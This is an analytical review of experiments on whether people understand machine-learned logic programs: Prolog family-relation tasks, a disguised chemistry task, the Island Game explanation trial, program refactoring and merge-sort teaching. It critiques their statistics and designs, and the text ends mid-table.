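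Each student worked through four programs, always in the same order: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Every program was named `p`. Some students saw `father`, `mother` and ordinary first names, while others saw `q1`, `q2` and people called `aa` or `ab`. Each student had the helper predicate `p1`, meaning "parent", in two of the four programs. Some had to suggest a name for `p` before answering the questions, and others did so afterwards.

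Participants answered seven questions about each program. In five, they judged whether `p` held for a given pair, such as Bill and Bob, and in two, they identified everyone who stood in the relation to a given person. They could always answer "don't know". On the grandparent questions, someone who guessed at random and never chose "don't know" would average 3 out of 7.

The procedure departed from the definition by letting the students look at the program while they answered, as people could in the earlier studies of decision sets and trees. The first page for each problem showed the family tree, the facts and the program, and the next page showed them again beside the first question or the naming task.

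The table shows the average score out of 7, with the number of students in brackets. Lengths are in symbols, and the last column combines the published averages for the three groups.

| | Length without / with helper | Named it correctly | Misnamed it | Gave no name | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 / 21 | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 36 / 21 | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) | 5.9 |
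| Great-grandparent | 96 / 24 | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 / 27 | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) | 4.2 |

Students did best on great-grandparent, the program with the longest text, and worst on ancestor, which is recursive and much shorter. If half of the students saw each version of great-grandparent, and everyone who saw the short version had a perfect score, those who saw all eight clauses would still have averaged about 5.5. So length and the number of alternatives can't be the main source of difficulty here. Students who misnamed the ancestor program, often with something too general such as "related", scored about as well as they would have by guessing.

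These comparisons are less certain because all the students got the problems in the same order. Great-grandparent came third, when students had had some practice, and ancestor came last. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness or loss of interest could explain the low scores for ancestor, and they planned another experiment with varied orders. But scores fell by two points between the third problem and the fourth, which seems large for tiredness alone, since the first problem took only about five minutes and later ones took less.

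Slower students tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.38 between time and score across all the problems. But differences in time account for only about 14% of the variation in scores, so a system that treated every slow reader as confused would often be mistaken. The time students took to name a predicate was a weaker guide. Students who gave the correct name were generally quicker, except for ancestor, but the difference was significant only for the version of grandfather without the helper. Schmid and colleagues still suggest that if a person can't quickly name a predicate, the system could highlight some pairs for which it holds.

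### Do names help?

For every program, the students who named it correctly scored higher than those who misnamed it. The gap was largest for ancestor, at 2.67 points. The researchers tested whether finding a name helps people to answer by asking some students for a name first. In general, this didn't improve their scores, although the notes from the London students suggest that finding a name does help. The researchers had expected an improvement because a student who knows that `p` means "grandparent" can look at the tree and skip the clauses.

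Muggleton and colleagues concede that being good at answering the questions may instead make students better at recognising the predicate. Both results could also depend on how well a student reads Prolog. Giving the correct name is therefore a good sign that someone has understood a program, but there is little evidence that asking people for a name helps them understand it.

When a program comes with meaningful names, the student doesn't have to work them out. Average scores were higher with `father` and `mother` than with `q1` and `q2` for all four programs. According to Muggleton and colleagues, the advantage was statistically significant only for grandfather (an estimated 1.55 points, p = 0.03) and borderline for great-grandparent (1.12 points, p = 0.069).

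Another problem with the grandfather result is that the two versions of the program, as printed in the papers, define different relations. Without the helper, X must be the father of one of Y's parents, which is what "grandfather" means. With the helper, the main clause is `p(X,Y) :- p1(X,Z), father(Z,Y)`, so X must be a parent of Y's father. That includes grandmothers on the father's side and leaves out grandfathers on the mother's side. The correct clause would be `p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), p1(Z,Y)`. If students saw the program as printed, those who read it accurately had good reason not to call it "grandfather", which may be partly why 46 of the 78 misnamed it. The difference in meaning could also explain why the benefit of familiar names for this program depended significantly on whether the helper was present.

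Without the grandfather program, the evidence that meaningful names help consists of one borderline result and differences in the same direction for the other programs. This is modest support for an idea most programmers would take for granted. The benefit also depends on the reader. Schmid and colleagues report that their London students answered most questions correctly whether or not the names were meaningful.

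### Do invented predicates help?

The researchers expected the helper to be most useful in the great-grandparent program, where it cuts the text to a quarter of its length. They found a borderline benefit only among students whose programs used meaningless names and who were not asked to name the program until after the questions. In that group, the estimated gain was 1.59 points (p = 0.09, so a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if the helper had no effect). Schmid and colleagues call this partial confirmation and point out that it was the hardest condition, in which students had the least other help.

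That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. If the students were evenly divided, the comparison involved about ten people with the helper and ten without. The study also covered several programs and conditions, so a borderline result could have appeared in one of them by chance. For the ancestor program, students who saw meaningless names did best without the helper. The helper saves only three symbols in that program, and the reader has to look up `p1` as well as follow the recursion.

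These results all concern a helper predicate for a concept that students already had, so they provide little evidence about an invented predicate in chemistry or medicine that has no everyday name. Schmid and colleagues say they also wanted to study predicates that are new to the reader.

*Towards Observing the Effect of Abstraction on Understandability of Explanations*, a later study by Saribatur, Langer and colleagues, found no benefit from simplifying explanations. They had expected simpler explanations to help people, partly because of the results on predicate invention. They simplified explanations by leaving out irrelevant conditions or by merging alternatives into one, such as "water or mud". The 71 participants, all psychology or computer science students, learned when flowers, mushrooms and cacti were "dangerous". For each kind, they saw two dangerous examples with explanations,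 then judged six new ones with no explanation in view.

Neither kind of simplification significantly affected accuracy or confidence. Saribatur and colleagues suggest that the original explanations may already have been easy enough. They also think the word "dangerous" may have made people more cautious, which some participants mentioned in their comments. Their procedure came closer than the family experiment to meeting the requirement that people work from memory, but it tested memory of explanations for examples, not of a complete program.

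### The chemistry task

The family experiment tested whether people could use programs, but no participants were given the examples alone, so it could not test Michie's criterion. To test it, Muggleton and colleagues ran a second experiment at Osnabrück in December 2016 with 43 undergraduates who had a good background in Prolog and logic but none in ILP.

The students had to imagine that they worked in a chemical laboratory. They received 21 observations such as `q1(ab,ac)`, meaning that substance ab goes into reaction q1 and substance ac comes out. They were also told that five pairs of substances were "exothermic", meaning that a reaction or chain of reactions leading from one to the other releases energy, and that five pairs were not. The fictitious chemistry was the family tree with the names changed, so that q1 stood for "father", q2 for "mother" and "exothermic" for "grandparent".

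The ILP system Metagol, which builds clauses by filling in templates, had learned four rules. The first is `exothermic(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q1(Z,Y)`, which means the pair X, Y is exothermic if q1 turns X into some Z and then turns Z into Y. The other three have the same form but use q1 then q2, q2 then q2, and q2 then q1.

These are all the ways to follow one reaction with another, so the whole program can be summarized in one sentence: a pair is exothermic if exactly two reactions in a row lead from the first substance to the second. The examples were well chosen to teach this, since the five exothermic pairs cover all four rules and the other pairs include some linked by a single reaction, one linked by three, and one in reverse order.

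Researchers randomly assigned 22 students to look for the rule themselves. Thirteen tried to write one down, in Prolog or English, and only one got it right. One student wrote only the last of Metagol's four rules, which covers two of the five exothermic pairs. Another listed two kinds of pair that were not exothermic and counted everything else as exothermic. That rule gives the right answer for eight of the ten examples but wrongly accepts the three-reaction chain and the reversed pair.

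These students then took a seven-question test modelled on the family one. Next they saw Metagol's rules and took a second test of the same form. The other 21 students saw the rules without first searching for them. They did an unrelated task instead, to balance the time and effort.

The first group, excluding the student who had found the rule, averaged 1.76 out of 7 before seeing Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards, a highly significant rise. The group who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33. This was not significantly different from the first group's later average (p = 0.119), so the experiment doesn't establish that searching for a rule first makes people better at using it.

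### Did this meet Michie's criterion?

Muggleton and colleagues call the result the world's first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. Taken literally, the criterion requires people who are taught the machine's output to outperform people who have only the data, and they did so here.

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 overstates the benefit somewhat, because the same students took both tests and had some practice by the second. A fairer comparison is between the students who went straight to the rules, who scored 4.33, and those who had only the examples, who scored 1.76. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues later named this kind of difference the explanatory effect in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020). Here it is 2.57 points, or 37 percentage points. Including the excluded student would raise the 1.76 only to 2.0, and the difference would still be more than three times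 its standard error.

Guessing would give an average score of about 3 on questions of this form, so students who initially averaged 1.76 must often have chosen "don't know" or followed a wrong rule. The paper doesn't report how often they chose "don't know", and the rules may have helped partly by making students willing to answer. The students who went straight to the rules scored only about 1.3 points above guessing. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some relational concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once explained. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second, since an average of 4.33 is low for people who know Prolog and have four short rules to apply.

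Those students are hardly typical of the people a learned rule might affect. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that further studies are necessary, and in 2018 they were running an experiment on people with no background in logic or programming, with the Prolog problems translated into ordinary language. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) also reports a trial with participants who had no background in programming. Nobody in the chemistry experiment received the rules in English, so there is no way to tell whether Prolog helped or hindered the students.

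The program was also small, with 36 symbols, no recursion, no invented predicates and four clauses of the same shape. It was an easy case by Michael Bain and Muggleton's earlier limit of 7±2 clauses per predicate. One small success is enough to demonstrate that ultra-strong learning can happen, but it doesn't show how often a system will achieve it or on what size of problem. Muggleton and colleagues add that people can benefit only when the machine has learned effectively. The rules in this experiment were perfect, so it couldn't show whether students would have noticed a bad one.

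It is also unclear whether the students worked from memory. Muggleton and colleagues don't state whether the rules stayed on the screen during the second test, but they describe the presentation as analogous to the one in the family experiment, where the program appeared again with the questions. The students must at least have been able to see the observations, since nobody could be expected to memorise 21 facts about substances called aa to aq. Someone who could see both the rules and the observations could answer by looking up one fact after another. So, strictly speaking, neither experiment has been shown to measure comprehensibility as the researchers defined it.

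### Applying a rule and understanding it

Looking up facts in this way would show that a student could execute the program, but most people mean more than that by understanding it. In the family experiment, the 18 students who misnamed the great-grandparent program still averaged 5.78 out of 7. Some of their wrong names were close, such as "greatgrandson", but the scores show that people can apply a program quite well without correctly saying what it defines.

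The questions could also fail to detect a serious misunderstanding. Of the five pairs in the yes-or-no questions about grandparents, four are a grandparent and a grandchild, and the fifth is a grandchild and a grandparent, in the wrong order. None is a parent and child or a great-grandparent and great-grandchild. A student who thought that `p` meant "ancestor" would have answered all five correctly, and would have got a perfect score because the best available answers to the other two questions under that reading were also the right ones. The faulty grandparent clause that made Jake a grandparent of Bob contains almost the same mistake. The definition requires a random sample of cases, and a larger sample would probably have included pairs that expose the mistake. The chemistry test had the same structure, so a student who believed that any chain of two or more reactions was exothermic could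 have done just as well.

Schmid and colleagues answer the general objection through their reading of Michie. He required the machine's output to be "operationally effective", which they take to mean that users understand both the output and its consequences. Questions about new pairs test whether people understand those consequences, just as a reading test includes answers that a child has to infer. This is a sensible standard for people who need to use a rule, and meeting it is much harder than telling a researcher that the rule looks clear. It also avoids having to judge what goes on in somebody's head.

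But it leaves out what William Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules, such as the reason for not giving tetracycline to young children. The chemistry students could not learn a reason like this, because the reactions were made up and nothing explained why two in a row should release energy. The fictitious subject helped the experiment by keeping prior knowledge from giving the answer away, but it also removed the knowledge an expert would use to question a rule.

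Ai and colleagues later used written answers as an additional check. In their study of a simple board game, participants had to explain their moves, and the researchers graded each explanation from 0 to 4. "This move gives me a pair" gets a low grade because it mentions only one of the relevant ideas. The highest grade requires a reason, for example that a move creates two threats and the opponent can block only one.

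## When explanations from learned rules made people worse, 2020–2021

The chemistry students received four short, correct rules, which helped them. Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether a correct explanation can also do harm, so that people end up worse at a task than if they had seen only examples. They needed a measure that could come out negative, so they defined the explanatory effect of a learned theory as

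E_ex = C_ex − C.

Here C is people's average accuracy on new cases of a concept after studying only a set of examples. C_ex is their average accuracy after briefly studying an explanation based on the theory that a learning system produced from those examples. Both values depend on the concept and on the group of people. The theory is beneficial to the group if C_ex is higher than C and harmful if it is lower.

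This definition compares two groups only on their scores after training. People who receive an explanation can therefore improve and still count as harmed if people without it improve more. A fall in their scores isn't enough to show harm, because the other group's scores may have fallen too, for example through tiredness.

### A disguised game

Ai and colleagues began with ordinary noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). They ran three trials, with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. None showed a consistent effect. The researchers think the adults knew the game too well to improve much and the information overwhelmed the pupils.

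They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which two players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands. Each territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three that share a resource. Three of the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses become islands, and the other five become resources. The centre square, for example, lies on four lines, so the matching territory belongs to one island and has three resources. Every position and move has an exact counterpart in the original game, but players can no longer see the lines.

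### How MIGO and MIPlain win

The rules the researchers explained to participants came from MIPlain, a variant of an earlier ILP system called MIGO. *Machine Discovery of Comprehensible Strategies for Simple Games Using Meta-interpretive Learning* (Muggleton and Hocquette, 2019) describes how MIGO learns by playing against an opponent that never makes a mistake. Against such an opponent, the learner's prospects can only stay the same or get worse. If it wins, each of its moves must have kept it in a winning position, so MIGO treats them all as positive examples. A perfect opponent can always force a draw from an empty board, so each game starts after both sides have made one move. Counting rotations and reflections as the same board, there are 12 such starting boards, and the learner can win from seven of them.

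MIGO knows only how to make a legal move and how to recognise a won or drawn board. It first learns to win in one move, adds that rule to its background knowledge, and uses it to learn to win in two. The two-move rule is as follows, with `safe` in place of MIGO's own label, `win_2_1_1`:

```
win_2(A,B) :- safe(A,B), not safe(B,C).
safe(A,B)  :- move(A,B), not win_1(B,C).
```

A move from board A to board B is safe if the opponent cannot win immediately from B. A move wins in two if it is safe and leaves the opponent no safe reply. This rule is short and easy to state in English, but it takes a lot of work to apply. If X's move leaves four empty squares, X must consider four replies by O and three answers to each, which makes 12 boards, and then do the same for any other move X is considering. Tiny chess programs that rely on search have the same drawback.

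MIPlain learns from negative examples as well. After a draw or a loss, it saves the game and later goes back over it with its latest strategy to find the bad moves. It also prefers programs that run efficiently. The most important difference is one more predicate, supplied by the researchers, that counts pairs. A pair is two marks by the same player in a line whose third square is empty. With this predicate, called `pairs` below, MIPlain learned the following rules for X, who moves first. The helper predicates have descriptive names here in place of MIPlain's numbered labels:

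```
win_1(A,B) :- move(A,B), won(B).

win_2(A,B) :- move(A,B), two_threats(B).
two_threats(B) :- pairs(B,x,2), pairs(B,o,0).

win_3(A,B) :- move(A,B), one_threat(B).
one_threat(B) :- pairs(B,x,1), reply(B).
reply(B) :- move(B,C), blocked(C).
blocked(C) :- pairs(C,x,0), ready(C).
ready(C) :- win_2(C,D), two_threats(D).
```

X wins in one move by completing a line. To win in two, X makes a move that leaves X with exactly two pairs and O with none. To win in three, X makes exactly one pair, O blocks it, and X is then in a position to win in two. One short game illustrates all three rules:

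```
 .  O  X      .  O  X      .  O  X      .  O  X
 .  .  .      .  .  .      .  .  O      .  .  O
 .  .  .      .  .  X      .  .  X      X  .  X

 start        one pair     O blocks     two pairs
```

On the last board, X has one pair along the bottom row and another on the diagonal, and O has none. O can block only one pair, so X completes the other. A player who counts pairs can see that X will win without working through the 12 boards.

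The count is reliable only if X has no immediate win. If two pairs share the same empty square, O can block both with one mark. But at least one of those pairs must have existed before X's last move, so X could have completed a line instead. The two-move rule, like a rule in a decision list, therefore depends on the reader trying the one-move rule first.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed two limits on when a learned theory can help people, one concerning learning the theory and the other concerning executing it. They call these limits a cognitive window, an idea that resembles Michie's human window.

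The learning limit is based on how many programs a learner could build. MIGO and MIPlain form clauses from templates called metarules. One of these is P(A,B) :- Q(A,B), R(B), where P, Q and R are gaps for predicates. Suppose there are m templates with at most j conditions each, and p predicates to put in the gaps. Each clause has one gap in its head and up to j in its body, so there are at most m × p^(1+j) possible clauses. A program of n clauses requires n such choices, which gives

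B = m^n p^((1+j)n).

For the Island Game, the researchers used four templates, two predicates (`move` and `pairs`) and at most two conditions, which makes 32 possible clauses. That gives 1,024 possible programs with two clauses, about a million (2²⁰) with four, and about 34 billion (2³⁵) with seven. Ai and colleagues conjecture that every group of people has a limit on the size of the space it can search, and that a theory from a larger space will harm the group.

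This conjecture treats people as searching for a rule among many candidates, even when someone has explained the rule to them. It is also less precise than it looks. The values of m, p and j are the same for all three of MIPlain's rules, so the formula only restates a limit on the number of clauses. The rules also use more than two predicates, because they also contain `won` and helpers such as `blocked`.

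Ai and colleagues suggest that a theory that is too long does harm, instead of merely failing to help, because people learn only part of it. In the game above, a player who remembers only that the first step is to make one pair has four squares to choose from. Three lead to a win, but the bottom-left corner does not. If X plays there, O blocks in the centre, which gives O a pair in the middle column, and X has to block that pair instead of making two pairs. With good play by O, the game is then a draw. Someone who had never heard the rule might have looked further ahead.

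The execution limit compares the work of applying a theory with the work of solving the problem from minimal knowledge. Ai and colleagues estimate this work by adding up the symbols a person has to keep track of. A variable costs 1, a constant costs 1 per character, and a final "true" or "false" costs 1. A predicate costs 1 plus the cost of everything inside its brackets. A board has nine squares, each marked x, o or e for empty, so it costs 1 + 9 = 10. Their example asks for a legal move from a board whose rows are `xxo`, `exe` and `oeo`, and the answer puts an x in the empty square of the bottom row. In the table, "before" and "after" stand for the two boards written out in full:

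| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| The question: `move(before, S)` | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| The answer: `move(before, after)` | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| True | 1 |
| Total | 34 |

Ai and colleagues predict that explaining a theory will bring no benefit if the theory takes at least as much work to execute as a benchmark program, which is one that uses as few of the supplied predicates as possible. For noughts and crosses, the benchmark is MIGO's program, which needs only `move` and `won`. MIPlain's rules for winning in two and three moves take less work to execute than MIGO's because they avoid much of the search. The two systems' rules for winning in one move are identical once repeated conditions are removed, so an explanation of that rule should not help.

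This way of counting favours MIPlain. It leaves out the work done inside a predicate, so checking that X has two pairs counts as 1 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 13, barely more than asking for a legal move. A person playing the Island Game has to look for pairs on three islands and among five resources. The training display reduced this work by printing the player's own pairs in bold.

### The Island Game trial

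Ninety people recruited through Mechanical Turk took part in the main trial, which lasted up to an hour. After one practice game, they answered 15 questions. Each question showed a board and asked for the best move. Five boards could be won in one move, five in two and five in three.

During training, participants chose between two possible moves in each of nine positions and then learned which was right. Everyone also learned what a pair was. Half of the participants in the main analysis also received explanations, which the researchers had translated from MIPlain's rules and adjusted by hand. For a three-move win, a series of captioned boards showed the player obtaining one pair, the opponent preventing a triplet, and the player obtaining two pairs while the opponent had none. Beside the wrong move, a similar series showed that the player did not have enough pairs.

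Participants then answered fifteen more questions, which were rotated and flipped versions of the first set. They could no longer see the explanations, so unlike the students in the family experiment, they had to work from memory.

The researchers analysed 58 people, 29 in each group, whose initial scores were within one standard deviation of the average for every type of question. They left out people who were already too good to improve and people who may have struggled with the website. Choosing participants by their scores before training shouldn't favour either group, but the results apply only to people whose initial scores are near the average.

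| Moves needed to win | Clauses in the rule | Cheaper to execute than MIGO's rule? | Expected effect | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | No | No benefit | No better than the group without explanations |
| Two | 2 | Yes | Benefit possible | Higher scores after training than the group without explanations (p = 0.028) |
| Three | 7, including the two for `win_2` | Yes | Harm | Lower scores after the explanations than before (p = 0.005) |

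The p-value for two-move wins comes from comparing the two groups after training. Their scores were similar beforehand, so this directly tests the effect of the explanations. For three-move wins, Ai and colleagues write that the groups started level and that the explained group's performance "reduced after receiving explanations". This wording implies that the p-value comes from comparing the explained group's scores before and after the explanations, but the researchers define harm by a different comparison.

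They also tried the Island Game with 13 students from a cognitive systems course at the University of Bamberg. Several others had dropped out, which left the groups uneven. After the same selection by initial score, seven students with explanations were compared with only two without, which is too few to support a conclusion either way. Scores varied widely among the students with explanations, and the researchers describe the decline in that group as insignificant, although their discussion cites the charts for both samples as evidence of harm.

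### How strong is the case for harm?

The evidence that explanations helped with two-move wins is reasonable but not strong. The study tested three types of question, so a common correction would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017, which is below the result's p-value of 0.028. However, both groups knew about pairs and learned which moves were right, so the main difference between them was the explanation of how to use that knowledge, which supports the result.

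The three-move result has a smaller p-value but is harder to interpret. If people without explanations also got worse, perhaps because these were the hardest questions in a long session, the explanations may have done little or no harm. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, a later paper by the same researchers, says that a test of significant benefit or harm should compare people with and without explanations, and that if the difference is not significant, the effect cannot be classified as either. A decline among people given explanations does not meet that standard by itself.

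Another set of results shows little sign of harm. Thirty of the online participants, 15 in each group, wrote down the reasons for some of their moves. Of the three-move answers they had to explain, 48% were right in the group given explanations and 52% in the other group, a small difference based on only 29 answers per group. These figures understate how well people played, because the researchers preferred to ask about moves that were wrong or had taken a long time.

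The result for one-move wins fits the execution limit, but it was almost certain anyway, because everyone already knew from the rules of the game that a move wins if it completes a line, which is all the explained rule says. Ai and colleagues count the absence of a significant benefit as confirmation of their prediction, but a trial of this size could easily miss a small benefit. By a standard calculation, a trial with 29 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

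The learning limit has a more serious problem, because the researchers estimated it from the trial that was supposed to test it. They counted how many of the three-move rule's conditions about pairs people mentioned in their written answers. Online participants seldom mentioned more than one and students seldom more than two, so the researchers inferred limits of two and four clauses. The three-move rule has seven clauses, which exceeds both limits. The researchers' own poster (Ai and colleagues) gives the limit for the online sample as four clauses instead of two.

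People's written answers are an uncertain guide to what they can learn. The sample of answers was weighted towards moves that people had got wrong, and someone who chose a bad move is unlikely to fully describe the right strategy. Half of the online participants who wrote answers had never seen the rule's explanation. Others may have understood more than they took the time to write. People may also be able to apply a rule that they can't describe correctly, as in the family experiment.

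The written answers also provide weak evidence that explanations improve people's own accounts of the game. Ai and colleagues counted an answer as high quality if it scored at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. For two-move wins, 2 of 37 answers from online participants given explanations were high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from those without. Among the students, 9 of 23 answers were high quality with explanations and 1 of 9 without. None of the 86 answers about three-move wins was high quality, with or without an explanation. This suggests that three-move strategies are hard to describe, but it doesn't show whether the rule's length caused the harm.

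Participants saw three captions and a series of pictures about one particular game, not the seven clauses themselves, and had to work out the general rule from several such cases. The captions may have been unclear or the screen too crowded, which is how the researchers explained the pupils' results in the earlier trials. Presenting the same seven clauses better might have helped.

*Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data*, a later review co-written by Ute Schmid, one of the researchers behind the trial, cites the trial when noting that explanations can be harmful by causing cognitive overload. But the trial recorded people's moves, response times and written answers, and did not measure mental load directly. Overload is the researchers' explanation for the fall in scores, and it is plausible. Ai's doctoral thesis from Imperial College, *Effects of machine-learned logic theories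 on human comprehension in machine-human teaching*, calls the theoretical work "preliminary".

### Testing the window independently

The same group's next trial mainly tested whether to teach merging or sorting first. Participants learned to merge two ordered rows of fruit by weighing the fruits in pairs, and half of them also received explanations based on learned rules. Among the 79 people analysed, explanations had no significant effect on scores for either merging or sorting. As with one-move wins, the researchers had predicted no effect for merging, because the learned program already used the minimum of background knowledge and so couldn't take less mental effort to apply than the benchmark. The trial was not a replication, because the researchers did not try to reproduce the earlier harm by explaining a theory that was too long.

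A proper test of the learning limit would set the limit in advance, using different people or a different task. Researchers could then write versions of one strategy with, say, two, four and seven clauses, and randomly assign people to one version or to examples alone. If the limit explains the harm, only people given versions above it should do worse than those given examples alone. In the Island Game trial, the longest rule also covered the hardest positions, so the effects of length and difficulty can't be separated.

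Researchers could test the execution limit by explaining MIGO's two-move rule to one group and MIPlain's to another. Both rules have two clauses and pick out the same winning moves, but MIPlain's takes much less work to apply. The window implies that only MIPlain's can help. Nobody in the trial saw an explanation of MIGO's rule, although comparing it with MIPlain's would most clearly distinguish how easy a rule is to state from how easy it is to use.

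Such a trial would need more people, about 64 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The group without explanations should also read something of similar length, so that tiredness affects everyone equally. The final questions should include positions that are not rotated copies of earlier ones.

Ai and colleagues offer their raw data on request. Anyone who has the data could compare the two groups' scores on three-move wins after training, which would show whether the explanations were harmful by the researchers' own definition.

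## Keeping larger programs readable, 2021–2026

Seven clauses may have been too many for people playing the Island Game, and programs learned from real data are often much longer. RIPPER, an older rule learner, produced about 180 rules to predict rain in Australia, as Wang and Gupta report in *FOLD-SE* (2022). Researchers have tried to make such programs manageable by shortening them, naming the parts that repeat, separating general rules from exceptions, and showing a user only the parts relevant to one case. They have usually measured the size of the result and assumed that readers would benefit.

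### The shortest program that fits

An ILP system can search for a short program from the start. Popper, one of the newer systems that Cropper and Dumančić survey, generates a whole program, tests it on the examples and uses each failure to narrow the search. If a program wrongly covers a negative example, every more general program will too, so Popper skips those. It tries smaller programs before larger ones, so the first one that fits is as short as possible.

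Take the task of finding the last element, X, of a list, L, where `tail` removes the first element and `head` returns it. Without recursion, a program for lists of up to three elements takes 15 literals, counting heads and conditions:

```
last(L,X) :- tail(L,M), empty(M), head(L,X).
last(L,X) :- tail(L,M), tail(M,N), empty(N), head(M,X).
last(L,X) :- tail(L,M), tail(M,N), tail(N,P), empty(P), head(N,X).
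```

With recursion, seven literals cover lists of any length:

```
last(L,X) :- tail(L,M), empty(M), head(L,X).
last(L,X) :- tail(L,M), last(M,X).
```

The shorter program may be harder to read. It is recursive and resembles the ancestor program, on which the Osnabrück students did worst, whereas each clause of the longer program makes sense by itself. A search for the shortest program could also return a wrong one, because the faulty grandparent rule, with "ancestor" where it should have "parent", is the same length as the correct rule.

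A program's length also doesn't measure how much work it takes to apply. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, a learner that considers only length can't distinguish an efficient sorting method from a slow one and will choose the shorter one. Cropper and Dumančić report that recursion helps machines generalise from few examples, but the argument that the shortest program suits human readers is based only on its length.

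### Moving repeated conditions into a helper

Researchers can also restructure a program after a machine has learned it. Dumančić, Guns and Cropper (2020), in *Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis*, present Knorf, a system that finds groups of conditions that recur and moves them into new helper predicates. Liu, Cerna and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Knowledge Refactoring using Constrained Optimisation*, developed a successor called MaxRefactor. They start from this program, in which the letters could stand for any conditions:

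```
g(A) :- p(A), q(A,B), r(B), s(A,B).
g(A) :- p(A), q(A,B), r(B), t(A,B).
g(A) :- p(B), q(B,C), r(C), w(A,B).
g(A) :- p(A), q(B,A), r(A), z(A,B).
```

Three of the four clauses share a pattern, and a helper for it reduces the program from 20 literals to 18:

```
aux1(A,B) :- p(A), q(A,B), r(B).
g(A) :- aux1(A,B), s(A,B).
g(A) :- aux1(A,B), t(A,B).
g(A) :- aux1(B,C), w(A,B).
g(A) :- p(A), q(B,A), r(A), z(A,B).
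```

Replacing `aux1` with its definition gives back the original program, so this kind of compression costs no accuracy. It can cost clarity, though. MaxRefactor can build helpers that don't match a group of conditions in any single clause. After adding two more clauses to the program, Liu and colleagues shorten it with a helper that has seven arguments. Here are its definition and one clause that uses it:

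```
aux3(A,B,C,D,E,F,G) :- p(A), p(B), q(C,D), q(E,F), r(G).
g(A) :- aux3(A,A,A,B,A,B,B), s(A,B).
```

The number of literals falls, but a reader now has to match seven variables at every use. Textual complexity, which counts variables as well as predicates, gives a different picture:

| Program | Literals | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Four clauses, no helper | 20 | 48 |
| The same with a two-argument helper | 18 | 46 |
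| The same with a three-argument helper | 16 | 47 |
| Six clauses, no helper | 30 | 71 |
| The same with the seven-argument helper | 22 | 92 |

By that count, the seven-argument helper makes the program 30% longer, and it is also hard to name. `aux1` describes a relation between two things, and an expert might recognise it, as most people recognise "parent". `aux3` bundles five unconnected conditions, and readers have to work out how they connect from the order of the variables in each clause. MaxRefactor uses only helpers with unconnected conditions because they fit the most clauses, and Liu and colleagues prove that this restriction never makes the smallest possible program larger. Shapiro's chess subproblems did not shorten his programs, but each had a name that a player could understand.

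Both teams report gains only for machines. Dumančić and colleagues found that learning from restructured knowledge could make predictions four times as accurate and halve the learning time. Liu and colleagues measured compression and speed, and did not test readers. The reductions in size on real data can also be small. MaxRefactor took five minutes to reduce a program about drug interactions from 700 literals to 630, then more than 40 hours to prove that 623 was the minimum.

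### Teaching the helper first

The fruit-weighing trial by Ai and colleagues did measure what people could do, and it tested whether they learn a complicated procedure more easily if they first learn part of it. The procedure was merge sort, which repeatedly merges short ordered rows into longer ones, and the part was merging. Given the weights 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, merge sort first produces the rows 4–6, 2–5 and 1–3, then merges the first two into 2–4–5–6, and finally merges that with 1–3.

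An ILP system called Metagol_O learned the following program for merging, shown with simpler names. A and B stand for the state of the whole task before and after a step.

```
merge(A,B)      :- take_rows(A,C), merge_rest(C,B).
merge_rest(A,B) :- compare(A,C), merge_rest(C,B).
merge_rest(A,B) :- compare(A,C), add_remaining(C,B).
```

The program takes two rows, compares the lightest fruit left in each, puts the lighter one next, and adds whatever remains when one row runs out. Once the system had learned merging, it needed only three clauses for sorting:

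```
sort(A,B) :- merge(A,C), sort(C,B).
sort(A,B) :- reload(A,C), sort(C,B).
sort(A,B) :- one_row(A,C), one_row(C,B).
```

Here `reload` makes the merged rows available for merging again, and `one_row` checks whether only one row is left. Without `merge`, the system needed five clauses, because taking rows, comparing fruits and adding the remainder each needed its own clause.

Ai and colleagues expected people to benefit in the same way, because a concept already learned shrinks the space of programs a learner must search. In their simplified calculation, a learner who has to build n clauses from p predicates faces pⁿ possibilities. To write a sorting program, someone who can already merge needs three clauses and has eight predicates, which gives 8³ = 512. Someone who can't merge needs five clauses and has six predicates, which gives 6⁵ = 7,776. Knowing how to merge adds predicates but reduces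 the number of clauses, which matters more because n is the exponent. The calculation leaves out the effort of learning to merge. Merging and sorting together take six clauses, one more than sorting without `merge`, so the advantage comes from learning in two smaller steps.

The researchers recruited 124 people through Mechanical Turk and gave them an eight-minute test of pattern puzzles. They analysed results from the 79 people whose scores were within one standard deviation of the average. These participants were in four groups of 19 or 20. Each group learned either merging or sorting first, with or without explanations of merging. The explanations used pictures and captions based on the machine-learned rules, such as a caption saying that fruit C goes before fruit B because it weighs less. Nobody received an explanation of sorting. In sorting practice, participants tried to use as few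 comparisons as a robot had used on the same row.

In the final test, each participant sorted eight rows of 6 to 10 fruits. Each row's score was the rank correlation between the participant's order and the correct one. If the correlation was negative, the researchers ignored the minus sign and halved it, so a perfectly reversed row scored 0.5. To work out which strategy each person was using, they compared the pairs of fruits that the person weighed with the pairs that 24 sorting programs would compare. The overall scores in the table are estimates calculated from the published averages for different strategies.

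| Group | Overall score | Strategy whose use grew most | People using it, practice → test | Score with it / with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
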